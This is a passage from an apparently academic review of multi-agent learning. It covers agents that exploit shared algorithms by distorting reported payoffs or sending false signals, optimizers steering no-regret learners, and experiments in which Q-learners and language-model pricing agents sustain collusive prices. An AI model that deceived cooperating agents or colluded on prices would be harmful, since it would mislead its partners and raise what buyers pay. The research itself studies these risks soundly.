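| Player 1, player 2 | Player 1's payoff × 2 | Player 2's payoff | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B, A | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| B, B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The group therefore moves to B, A. Any weight above 5/3 causes this move. The experimentation constant c does not affect which outcome is stable.

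Player 2 can defend against this by also using b = 1, which makes the weights equal again and returns the pair to A, A. Since b cannot exceed 1, a designer can prevent this particular deviation by setting every agent to b = 1 from the start.

### An agent with an algorithm of its own

That defence works only against agents that keep to the shared algorithm. Shah and Marden also constructed a different completely uncoupled algorithm, which never experiments while content. Instead, it sometimes becomes discontent for no outside reason, far more often when its payoff is low.

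In their example, player 2 uses b = 1. With ε = 0.01, player 1 gives up a payoff of 0.5 in about one round in three, but a payoff of 0.8 in only about one round in 840. Each time it gives up, it acts at random, which changes player 2's payoff and usually makes player 2 discontent as well. The two then search again until they settle on an outcome, and only B, A lasts. Shah and Marden prove that in every interdependent game, an agent of this kind brings the group to the outcome with the highest payoff for itself, regardless of the others' payoffs.

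Player 1 succeeds largely because player 2's algorithm searches again after every disturbance, so player 1 can keep disturbing play until it reaches the outcome player 1 prefers. Always playing B would not achieve this, because player 2 would settle on B too. The proof requires the deviating agent's settings to fit its highest possible payoff and the smallest gap between its payoffs, so its designer needs to know something about the game in advance.

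### Why no replacement algorithm would be safe

A designer might hope to find another completely uncoupled algorithm that maximises welfare and leaves nobody a reason to deviate. Shah and Marden prove that none exists. Their argument needs no details of the algorithm:

1. Suppose that some completely uncoupled algorithm maximises welfare in every interdependent game when all agents run it.
2. Player 1 runs this algorithm too, but replaces each payoff it receives with a distorted number before the algorithm processes it. The distortion keeps the payoffs in the same order and only changes the distances between them.
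3. The other agents see only their own actions and payoffs. Everything they observe is exactly what they would observe in a different game, one in which the distorted numbers were player 1's true payoffs and everyone was honest.
4. By assumption, the algorithm maximises welfare in that other game. The group therefore maximises a sum that contains player 1's distorted payoff.
5. Player 1's designer chooses the distortion so that this sum is largest where player 1's true payoff is high.

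In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the following distortion is enough:

| Player 1, player 2 | Player 1's true payoff | Distorted payoff | Player 2's payoff | Distorted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| B, A | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B, B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

The group goes to B, A, and player 1 earns 0.8 where honesty would have earned it 0.5.

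If both designers use this distortion, the distorted total is 0.90 at both (A, B) and (B, A). By symmetry, the players divide their time equally between these two outcomes, and each averages 0.4. The designers therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 0.5 if neither distorts and 0.4 if both do, while a lone distorter gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.

### Why observation changes the result

The learning equilibria of the previous section rely on information that a completely uncoupled algorithm lacks, so this theorem does not contradict them. Marden and colleagues also note in a footnote that most equilibria of repeated games require agents to respond to what they see others do. An agent running Foolproof Cooperative Learning sees player 1 choose B and retaliates, but a completely uncoupled agent sees only that its payoff from A has fallen from 0.5 to 0. Since it doesn't know the game,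 it cannot tell whether its partner has defected or is pursuing the welfare of both in a game with different payoffs.

Seeing only an agent's actions does not always help, as Brafman and Tennenholtz showed with two games that look identical to player 1. A distorting agent hides how much it values each outcome, so the others would also need to know its payoffs.

The theorem also leaves room for guarantees in narrower classes of games, such as the previous section's games in which all agents always receive the same payoff. It shows only that for every algorithm of this kind, there is some game in which some agent gains by deviating. Shah and Marden do not estimate how common such games are in practice. Their theorem also does not cover algorithms with a more modest aim, such as reaching the best of the Nash equilibria, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma would mean B, B.

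Time is a more practical limitation. The results on the mood-based algorithm describe the long run as ε goes to zero, but less exploration means slower learning, as Kiremitci and Sayin (2026) point out in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*. On the farm with four turbines, c must be at least 4. With ε = 0.01, a content turbine would experiment once in 100 million rounds, which is about 190 years at one round a minute. The wind would change long before the group settled. This undermines the guarantee at such settings, and the theory gives little indication of how much a deviating agent could gain or destroy within the life of a real wind farm.

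### When different learners do little harm

Some systems tolerate mixed learning rules. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) presents a family of uncoupled algorithms for two-player zero-sum games. The family includes fictitious play, where an agent responds to the average of its opponent's past actions. Two agents can use different algorithms from the family and still converge. However, these games have no cooperation to lose, because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

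A closer comparison is an auction for a divisible resource such as bandwidth, where each bidder receives a share proportional to its bid. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) proves that bidders with the same gradient-based learning rule reach the Nash equilibrium even if their step sizes differ, so that some adjust their bids faster than others. In Shah and Marden's case, by contrast, changing one parameter was enough to move the outcome.

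In both proofs, changing the parameter has the same effect as multiplying the agent's payoffs by a constant. This does not affect a Nash equilibrium, which depends only on which of its own actions each agent prefers, but it does change the sum of payoffs, which depends on how one agent's gains compare with another's. An algorithm that maximises welfare has to compare gains across agents, and nothing in a completely uncoupled system stops an agent from inflating its own.

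Ben Mazziane and colleagues also simulated groups of ten bidders in which some used one learning rule and the rest used another. These groups did not appear to converge to the equilibrium. When nine bidders always chose the best response to the previous round and one used a gradient-based rule, the gradient-based bidder's bids kept oscillating, and its payoff repeatedly dropped well below the equilibrium level. But averaged over time, payoffs in all the mixtures stayed between 0.64 and 0.67, compared with about 0.655 at equilibrium. Payoffs are scaled from the worst to the best possible at any combination of bids, so a small difference may matter more to a bidder than it appears to. None of the bidders used a rule designed to exploit the others.

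### Adding a signal

Shah and Marden suggest that letting agents communicate or coordinate may make them robust. Several algorithms already add a small amount of communication, mainly to speed up learning. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025), agents tell one another whether they are content, and the total welfare lost during learning grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Kiremitci and Sayin extend this approach to networks where agents can reach only their neighbours and links sometimes fail.

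In the original scheme, each agent tries an action for a while and compares its payoff with what other actions would have given. If the shortfall is within a set tolerance, the agent signals that it is content with a probability that rises with its payoff. Otherwise it signals discontent. The agents later commit to the actions for which they most often all signaled that they were content. Among the outcomes every agent can tolerate, the one with the highest welfare is the most likely to produce that unanimous signal, so the group ends up there.

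The guarantee again assumes that everyone follows the scheme. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent at (A, A) could gain 0.3 by switching to B, so cooperation requires a tolerance of at least 0.3. At (B, A), player 2 could gain only 0.2 by switching, so with this tolerance it will sometimes approve of that outcome too. Player 1 can exploit this by signaling that it is content only when it receives 0.8, its payoff at (B, A). That becomes the only outcome both agents ever approve, so the pair commits to it. Player 2 sees player 1's signals but cannot check whether they reflect player 1's actual payoffs.

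## Profiting from a different algorithm

A designer who knows how a rival's algorithm learns can also profit without sending false signals. Many learning algorithms favour whichever action has brought the highest reward so far, so an opponent can choose its early moves to steer what the learner does later.

### Regret and the Stackelberg value

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies this kind of exploitation in two-player games. One player, the learner, runs a standard learning algorithm. The other, the optimizer, knows this and chooses its actions accordingly. In round t, the optimizer plays a_t and the learner plays b_t, and their payoffs are u_O(a_t, b_t) and u_L(a_t, b_t).

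The learner's regret is how much more it would have earned over all the rounds by sticking to the best single action:

regret = max over b of Σ [u_L(a_t, b) − u_L(a_t, b_t)]

Swap regret, or calibrated regret, is stricter. For each action the learner used, it asks whether another action would have been better on the same occasions:

swap regret = max over π of Σ [u_L(a_t, π(b_t)) − u_L(a_t, b_t)]

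Here π is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, such as "play Right wherever I played Left, and change nothing else". A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. A no-swap-regret algorithm guarantees the same for swap regret.

The Stackelberg value V is the most the optimizer could earn in a single round by committing to a strategy first and letting the learner respond as best it can:

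V = max of u_O(α, b), over all α and b such that b is a best response to α

The strategy α can be mixed, assigning a probability to each action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, B is the best response to every strategy, so V is only 0.2. In the concert game, where Bach gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 1, player 1 can commit to Bach. Player 2 then gets 1 by also choosing Bach and 0 otherwise, so V is 4 for player 1.

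The optimizer can get arbitrarily close to V per round against any no-regret learner, unless the learner has an action that is never better than some mixture of its others. In the concert game, even an agent that never learns can do this as player 1 by going to Bach every time, because the learner soon finds that Stravinsky gives it nothing.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

The optimizer can sometimes do better still against a mean-based learner, which nearly always plays an action whose total payoff over the past rounds would have been at or near the highest. Deng and colleagues note that several popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader. Their example is a game with two rows and three columns (the optimizer's payoff comes first):

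| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer: bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(In the original, the 0.01 is a small positive number that depends on how closely the learner follows past totals.)

The optimizer gets 2 when it plays bottom and the learner plays right. But if the optimizer commits to bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the optimizer gets −2. If it commits to bottom half the time or less, no column gives it more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

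Now suppose they play 10,000 rounds, and the optimizer plays top for the first 5,000 and bottom for the rest. During the first half, left gives the learner 0.01 a round, so the learner plays it and the optimizer gets 0. At the halfway point, left has a total of 50, right has 0 and middle has −5,000. Once the optimizer switches to bottom, left loses 1 a round, and after 50 rounds left's total drops below right's. Middle now gains 1 a round, but its total only reaches 0 at the very end. The learner therefore plays right for about 4,950 rounds, and the optimizer gets 2 in each of them, for a total of 9,900, or about 1 a round over all 10,000 rounds.

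Despite this, the learner's regret is close to zero, because it earned about 0 in total and no single column would have earned it more than 0 over the whole game. Its swap regret is large, because middle would have earned it 1 more each of the 4,950 times it played right.

The optimizer's plan is fixed in advance and works against every mean-based learner, so its designer only needs to know that the learner is mean-based. Finding the most profitable plan for a given game is harder. Deng and colleagues describe this as a control problem with one dimension for each of the learner's actions, and they leave open whether the solution can be computed.

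### What a no-swap-regret learner prevents

A learner with no swap regret limits the optimizer to the Stackelberg value V, apart from gains that vanish as the game gets longer. In the rounds where the learner played right, the frequencies of the optimizer's actions form a mixed strategy. If swap regret is negligible, right must be close to a best response to that mixture, since otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping right for another action. So in these rounds the optimizer earned, on average, about what it would get by committing to the mixture and having the learner respond with right, which is at most V by definition. The same argument applies to every other action that the learner played often, so the optimizer's overall average cannot exceed V by much.

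In the three-column game, a no-swap-regret learner that had played left throughout the first half would have to move to middle for most of the second half. The optimizer would then get −2 a round.

Low swap regret is also nearly necessary for this protection. According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), for any algorithm without it, there is some game in which an optimizer can earn more than its Stackelberg value at a steady rate. However, Deng and colleagues prove that an ordinary no-regret algorithm is enough in games where the payoffs always add up to the same number, and in games where the learner has only two actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-action game, but the learner is safe there because it defects, which leaves no cooperation to exploit.

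The guarantee also has practical limits. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the optimizer's payoff may approach the Stackelberg value very slowly, so an exploiter could profit for a long time before it does. In games where players have private information or move in sequence, the learner needs a stronger property than low swap regret.

### High prices without threats

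Limiting an exploiter to its Stackelberg value does not help third parties if that value is high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a simple market. Two sellers have no costs, and each sets a price of at most 1 in every round. The cheaper seller makes all the sales, or the two split them if their prices are equal. Buyers purchase the same total amount at any price, so a monopolist would charge 1, while competition drives the price almost to zero.

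The first seller deploys a no-regret learner, and the second then looks for a pricing policy that earns well against it. Even a careless policy has a large effect. Suppose the second seller draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p, so its expected profit is p(1 − p), which is highest at a price of 0.5. The learner settles there and earns 0.25 a round. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is below 0.5 and earns 0.125 a round. Buyers pay 0.375 on average.

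The second seller can do better by randomizing its price so that the chance of it being above p is 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. The learner now earns an average of 0.37 a round at any price in this range. At 0.5, for example, it sells 74% of the time, and at 0.9, 41%. A slight change in the probabilities makes the learner settle just below 1. The second seller then undercuts it in 63% of rounds, at an average price of about 0.58, and also earns 0.37. Buyers pay about 0.74 (2/e) on average, the same share of the monopoly price that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report from their numerical work. The shares they can prove are much smaller.

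Many economists reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers maintain because they expect punishment for undercutting. They attribute other high prices to a seller's failure to maximise its profit. Here, the second seller draws its prices from the same distribution in every round, so it cannot punish anyone. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that if the first seller uses a no-swap-regret learner, there is a fixed distribution for the second that makes the two algorithms a Nash equilibrium, so neither seller can gain by switching. The learner already responds as well as it can to the second seller's prices, and it limits the second seller to the Stackelberg value, which the fixed distribution already earns.

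However, prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers in this market use mean-based no-regret algorithms, or when both use no-swap-regret algorithms. The competitive outcome is therefore not robust to one seller using a different algorithm. Both sellers gain from the deviation, and buyers pay higher prices. This makes it hard to certify a pricing algorithm as competitive by itself (a later section discusses regret as a regulator's test).

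The model overstates what sellers can gain, because real buyers purchase less or go elsewhere when prices rise. It also has only two sellers, each able to observe the probabilities behind the other's prices. The result also holds in a version where the more expensive seller keeps some customers, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price.

### Choosing the parameters of a learner

If one seller can gain by switching algorithms, the other may want to switch as well. Researchers treat this choice of algorithms as a game between designers, or meta-game. They simulate the profits for every pair of algorithms and look for a Nash equilibrium.

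*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski et al., 2025) presents a meta-game in which each designer sets three parameters of a Q-learning agent, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term value of each action in each situation. The parameters are the learning rate (how far each new result moves the estimates), the exploration rate (how often the agent tries a random price) and the discount factor. Each parameter can take ten values, so a designer has 1,000 options and there are a million pairs. The researchers simulated every pair 40 times, for 40,000 rounds each time. The two agents sold the same product at whole-number prices from 0 to 6, and each saw only the other's last price.

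In the only equilibrium found, both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. These agents price at random more than a quarter of the time and give little weight to future rewards. Their prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level.

The most profitable pairs are all asymmetric. One agent learns fast, explores often and gives the future a lot of weight, while the other learns slowly, explores little and gives it little weight. The second agent earns more. In each of these pairs, at least one designer could gain by changing their agent's parameters, so Carissimo and colleagues argue that such pairs require designers to coordinate, which they call orchestration. On this view, sustained high prices between Q-learners are evidence that their designers had an agreement.

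That conclusion depends heavily on how one scores the algorithms. The equilibrium above is based on profits from the first round onward, so every random price costs money. When Carissimo and colleagues scored only what the agents had learned by the end, the equilibrium moved to a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.44. A firm that can train its agent in a simulator before deployment is closer to this second case. Carissimo and colleagues also argue that designers should not choose exploration rates that start high and decline over time, which many earlier experiments used. But the designers in their simulation could choose only fixed rates, so it does not test this claim directly.

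### Choosing a pretrained policy

Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, assumed that firms do train their agents first and then deploy them against strangers. In their main experiment, they ran 500 training games between pairs of Q-learners, which gave them 1,000 pricing policies. They measured how well each policy did with its training partner and how well it did against a best response to it. From these scores they formed three groups:

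- "Less colluding" policies earn little with their training partner but are moderately hard to exploit. They mostly price competitively.
- "Colluding" policies earn a lot with their training partner but do badly against a best response.
- "Robustly colluding" policies do well against both. Even an opponent that maximises its own profit finds it worthwhile to keep prices high.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has familiar examples of the last two groups. Always cooperating works well with a cooperative partner but is easy to exploit. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, also cooperates with such a partner, but a patient opponent does best by cooperating with it.

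A designer in this meta-game chooses a group of policies and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. The learning rate determines how quickly the policy adapts after deployment. The simulation draws a policy from the group at random and never pairs it with itself or with its training partner. Designers can also deploy a fast learner with a random starting policy. The agents then play for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if they update prices every 15 minutes.

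Luo and colleagues report results as a collusion index:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit measure is 0% when the sellers earn what they would under competition and 100% when they earn as much as a joint monopoly. The study covers Q-learning, language models and UCB (upper confidence bound), a bandit algorithm. Bandit algorithms learn by trial which of several options gives the best reward. UCB adds a bonus to the average profit so far of prices it has rarely tried, then picks the price with the highest total. Luo and colleagues adapted it to take the last round's prices into account.

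The table applies the formula to the average profits that Luo and colleagues list for some of the pairings designers choose in equilibrium. They round these profits to two decimals, so the indices are approximate.

| Algorithm and unit costs | Designers' choices | Average profits | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 1 and 1 | Both colluding, fast learning | 0.28, 0.28 | 50% |
| Q-learning, 0.8 and 0.8 | Both less colluding, slow learning | 0.29, 0.29 | 29% |
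| Q-learning, 1 and 0.8 | Robustly colluding against less colluding, both slow | 0.19, 0.36 | 27% |
| UCB, 1 and 1 | Both colluding | 0.30, 0.30 | 67% |
| Language model, 1 and 1 | Two different prompts and histories | 0.31, 0.31 | 75% |

For the first pairing, Luo and colleagues report an index of about 70%, based on a running average over 100 rounds. The profits in the table probably imply a lower figure because they include the early rounds, when the agents were still adapting to each other.

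Collusion between Q-learners fell when both sellers had lower costs, although they then had more to gain from it. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a stronger temptation to undercut. When costs are unequal, the lower-cost seller has an advantage in a price war, and its designer chooses a competitive policy that adapts little. The other designer does best with a policy that is hard to exploit. The profits in the table suggest that a modest part of the collusion persists in this market, although Luo and colleagues conclude that none does. Emilio Calvano and colleagues found an index of 75.9% in an influential 2020 experiment where costs were even more unequal but both sellers used the same algorithm with the same settings. This suggests that collusion between sellers with unequal costs depends partly on designers not choosing their algorithms in their own interest.

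The language-model agents all ran on GPT-5-mini, a small and now older model, and differed only in their instructions and the history of play in their prompts. They could choose from only four prices and played just 50 rounds, so their index is not comparable with the others. An agent with no history and no strategic advice mostly set the competitive price. One of the two equilibrium agents had a history of play against a Q-learning policy and the other had a history against tit-for-tat, both of which collude robustly. The agent with the tit-for-tat history was also instructed to predict the other seller's strategy and respond to it. Against some opponents, after long periods of competition, it kept proposing high prices until cooperation resumed.

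This study finds much more collusion than Carissimo and colleagues did. The main reason is probably that its agents start with policies that already support high prices, and the results exclude the profits they gave up while learning those policies. Although the simulation separates agents that trained together, every Q-learning policy was also trained in the same simulated market against another Q-learner. Carissimo and colleagues might call this a form of orchestration.

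Collusion also depended on which policies the designers could choose from. In one test, Luo and colleagues added agents that start with lower profit expectations, as if their designers doubted that the rival would cooperate. The fast-learning colluding policy dropped out of the equilibrium, and both designers chose robustly colluding policies with low expectations. These earned about 0.25 each, an index of only 25%. An equilibrium in a meta-game holds only among the algorithms the researchers included, and a designer could write many others.

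### What self-play scores predict

The Q-learning results also show that self-play profit can be a poor predictor of which algorithm designers will choose. At equal costs of 1, the agent with a random starting policy earned the highest average profit against its own kind, 0.29, yet no designer chose it in equilibrium. Against a fast-learning colluding agent, its profit fell to 0.27 while the other agent earned 0.31. A researcher who ranked the algorithms by self-play would therefore have predicted a market that does not last once designers can choose their algorithms.

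Much of the cooperation in self-play comes from the policies having trained together. Such policies reached an index above 80% with little or no further learning. When Luo and colleagues paired policies from different training runs and did not let them adapt, most pairs earned less than they would have under competition, at least over the first 100 rounds. In the main experiment, adaptation restored part of the lost profit, so an early breakdown in cross-play does not guarantee buyers lasting low prices.

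Self-play can also make an algorithm look safer than it is. The no-regret learners in the previous market set competitive prices with each other but near-monopoly prices with a well-chosen partner. A self-play test may therefore overstate the danger of one algorithm and understate that of another. It is most informative about a market where all sellers buy the same software and have no reason to replace it.

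There is much less evidence about markets that mix types of algorithm. Luo and colleagues tested one such mix by adding the Q-learner with a random starting policy to the meta-game for UCB. Most other Q-learning strategies had beaten this agent, but it did well against UCB and received nearly half the weight in the new mixed equilibrium. UCB had shown the higher collusion index in games between agents of the same type, but its policies were easier to exploit. Luo and colleagues leave fuller meta-games across algorithms to later work, so this line of research does not yet show how much collusion would survive if designers could choose freely among all three types.

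### When one model advises both players

Self-play matters more if copies of the same agent often meet. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models a population whose members take instructions from a few language models. The language models are the strategic players, and each tries to maximise the total payoff of its clients, the people it advises.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −5. One AI model advises 90% of the population, another advises the remaining 10%, and clients are paired at random. The majority model's clients mostly meet each other, and such a pair gets a combined −4 if both cooperate, −5 if only one does, and −8 if neither does. The majority model therefore recommends cooperation to all its clients. The minority model's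 clients mostly meet these cooperators, so it recommends defection. On average, the majority model's clients get −2.3 and the minority model's get −0.4.

With the payoffs from the first section, the same calculation gives 0.45 and 0.74. Here the large model's good self-play score accurately predicts how it does in most of its encounters, but the smaller rival still does better because it uses a different algorithm.

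A large share is not always a handicap. In a game that rewards being in the majority, clients of the larger model do better, and in a third example a medium-sized model does best. If each model advises people in only one role, such as only buyers or only sellers, shared advice does not change the equilibria of the original game.

When the game repeats, patient models can also sustain cooperation with each other. Shaki and colleagues prove that almost any achievable outcome can be an approximate equilibrium, as long as each model gets more than the others could limit it to. Defections are hard to attribute, however, because the models see what clients did but not which model advised them. If slightly too many clients defect, any of several models could be responsible.

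The proof solves this by inspecting one model at a time. The model under inspection makes test moves at random moments, and its share of clients limits how large a change it could cause alone. If the others detect a larger change, some other model must have deviated too, and the inspection moves on. If too many changes are small enough for the inspected model to have caused alone, the others punish it for a fixed period.

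This theoretical result assumes that people follow the advice exactly, that everyone knows each model's share of clients, and that those shares stay fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, any single client of the large model would gain by moving to the small one. If people were free to switch, the large model would lose clients because its advice is cooperative, and if its share became small enough, there would no longer be a reason for it to recommend cooperation in a single round.

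## Price collusion among differently built pricing agents

Sellers who keep prices high face a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each can earn more by undercutting the rest. Two recent studies put different pricing agents together in such a market, and their results seem to conflict on whether prices stay high.

### The patience condition

Suppose that every seller follows a pricing version of GRIM, the rule from the first section. It charges a high price until someone undercuts, then charges the competitive price forever. Let π_C be a seller's profit per round while everyone keeps the price high, π_D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and π_N its profit under competition. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the high price is worth π_C / (1 − δ) in total. Undercutting is worth π_D now and π_N in every later round, or π_D + δπ_N / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that undercutting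 brings no gain when

π_C ≥ (1 − δ)π_D + δπ_N,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N).

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a market that puts numbers on this condition. Four sellers have a cost of 1 per unit, and seller i sells

q_i = exp((2 − p_i) / 0.25) / [1 + Σ exp((2 − p_j) / 0.25)],

where the sum covers all four sellers and the 1 stands for buyers who purchase nothing. Under competition, each seller charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 a round. A joint monopoly would charge 2.05, and each seller would earn 0.20. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its profit rises to 0.34. The threshold for this undercut is therefore (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. The most tempting undercut is to about 1.60, which raises the threshold to 0.56. With only two sellers in the same market, the threshold would be about 0.39.

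The condition has to hold for every seller, so the least patient seller determines whether a collusive price can be sustained. That seller may only limit how high the price can go, rather than prevent collusion, because lower prices are easier to sustain. In Lee's market, sustaining a price of 1.60 requires a discount factor of only about 0.26, so a seller with a discount factor of 0.3 would rule out the monopoly price but not a price of 1.60.

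If a round lasts a day, ordinary interest rates imply a discount factor above 0.999, so nearly every firm is patient enough to sustain collusion. Short-sightedness is more likely to come from the software, for example when an algorithm maximises only the current round's profit.

### Unequal patience, data and algorithms

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several such differences in a two-seller version of this market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The main agent ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each round, the agent read its cost, its discount factor, its last pricing plan and up to 100 rounds of history, but not the demand formula. A run ended when the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Each pairing had ten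 runs.

The last column below is an approximate collusion index, from 0 (competition) to 1 (joint monopoly), calculated as if both sellers charged the average price.

| Pair | Average price | Above competitive price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models (δ = 0) | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| Two patient models (δ = 0.95) | 1.80 | 22% | 0.9 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 0.5 |
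| One sees the rival's prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 32 billion against 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% | 0.9 |
| Language model against fixed Q-learner | 1.51 (lower price) | 2% | – |
| Language model against learning Q-learner | 1.58 (lower price) | 8% | – |

Unequal patience roughly halved the price increase. The theory predicts a smaller increase when patience is unequal, but in this case it predicts none, since a seller with a discount factor of 0 should undercut any collusive price. The Stackelberg value from the previous section may explain the remaining increase. If one seller in this market commits to a price of about 1.64, the other's best response is about 1.55. Both then earn more than under competition, and the average price is 8% above the competitive one. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at about 1.65 and the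 short-sighted one at about 1.60. Much of the 10% increase could therefore come from one agent pricing high and the other responding, without any threat.

For unequal data, Keppo and colleagues adapt the patience condition to a rival that notices an undercut only with probability ρ. The threshold becomes

(π_D − π_C) / [(π_D − π_C) + ρ(π_C − π_N)].

With the figures for Lee's market, it rises from 0.54 to 0.70 when the rival notices cheating half the time. A seller's incentive to cheat depends on the rival's data, so the better-informed seller has more reason to cheat. The experiment fits this prediction. In the run described in detail, the agent without price data chose 1.60 and stayed there. The other agent first tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55.

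However, Keppo and colleagues did not test two agents that both lacked price data. In the experiments from the first section, language-model agents given only a summary of their own profits drifted towards competitive prices even when competing with copies of themselves. The low price here may come from the missing data rather than the difference between the agents.

The Q-learning result is also hard to interpret. Keppo and colleagues trained two Q-learners together until their choices stopped changing, then paired one of them with the language model. No pair met the 5% test within 1,000 rounds, and they conclude that mixing the two types disrupts collusion entirely. But the test measures only whether the two prices are close, and two short-sighted models passed it at the competitive price. When the Q-learner kept learning, even the lower of the two prices ended 8% above the competitive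 level. The pairing also separated the Q-learner from its training partner. Luo and colleagues found that this alone can destroy collusion between two Q-learners, at least if neither adapts, so any disruption may not be due to the language model.

Pairing models of unequal size barely lowered the price, but the models took 458 rounds on average to reach agreement instead of 195. In the run described in detail, the smaller model ended near 1.80 and the larger one undercut it at 1.75. At those prices, the larger model earns about 0.34 a round and the smaller one 0.30. Both models belong to the same family, so this test does not cover models from different developers.

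Keppo and colleagues also added more patient copies of the 32-billion-parameter model. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, all measured against the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls to 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Against these prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Three sellers charged 2.00, the joint-monopoly price. Collusion in larger markets was therefore more durable than the reported figures suggest.

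In a check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing, two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, compared with 2.00 under unequal patience and 2.09 under unequal data. Keppo and colleagues take these lower prices as support for their main result, but all three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.92. At 2.31, so many buyers leave that each seller earns about 0.24 a round, barely more than the 0.22 it would earn under competition. At the mixed pairs' average prices, a seller would earn 0.32 or 0.33. The difference between the agents therefore lowered prices for buyers but probably also raised the sellers' profits.

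When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell to 1.04, which is just above cost and far below the competitive price. An owner would therefore have little reason to add the instruction voluntarily.

### Four models in one market

Lee gave every agent the same goal and data and varied only the underlying model. Each agent had to maximise long-run profit and saw the last 20 rounds, including every seller's prices, along with a short plan and insight it had written itself. The four models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its provider offered, with reasoning at the lowest setting. The results may not hold for the same companies' stronger models.

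Lee tested 11 market compositions, each with four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each of the four models. Lee ran each composition 20 times for 200 rounds, and the table covers the last 50 rounds. For each mixed market, the third column gives the average of the indices its models reached when each competed only against copies of itself. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

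| Market | Collusion index | Average of own-copy markets | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
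| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low index can result from overpricing as well as from competition. The four GPT agents mostly drifted to prices between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price, and lost so many buyers that they earned less than they would have by competing. Four of the Gemini runs got stuck at 3.00, with the same result. In both markets, buyers were worse off on average than they would have been under a cartel.

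Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The collusion index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, a difference well within the range of chance. Lee attributes the variation to the first 30 rounds. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Both cut their prices at first, then almost stopped changing them, so a market with two Gemini agents tended to settle at a high price. DeepSeek cut its price more readily, so a market of Claude and DeepSeek settled lower. With one copy of each model, the single Gemini agent could not keep the price up, and half the runs ended near competitive prices. Buyers in that market got almost all the benefit that competition would have given them.

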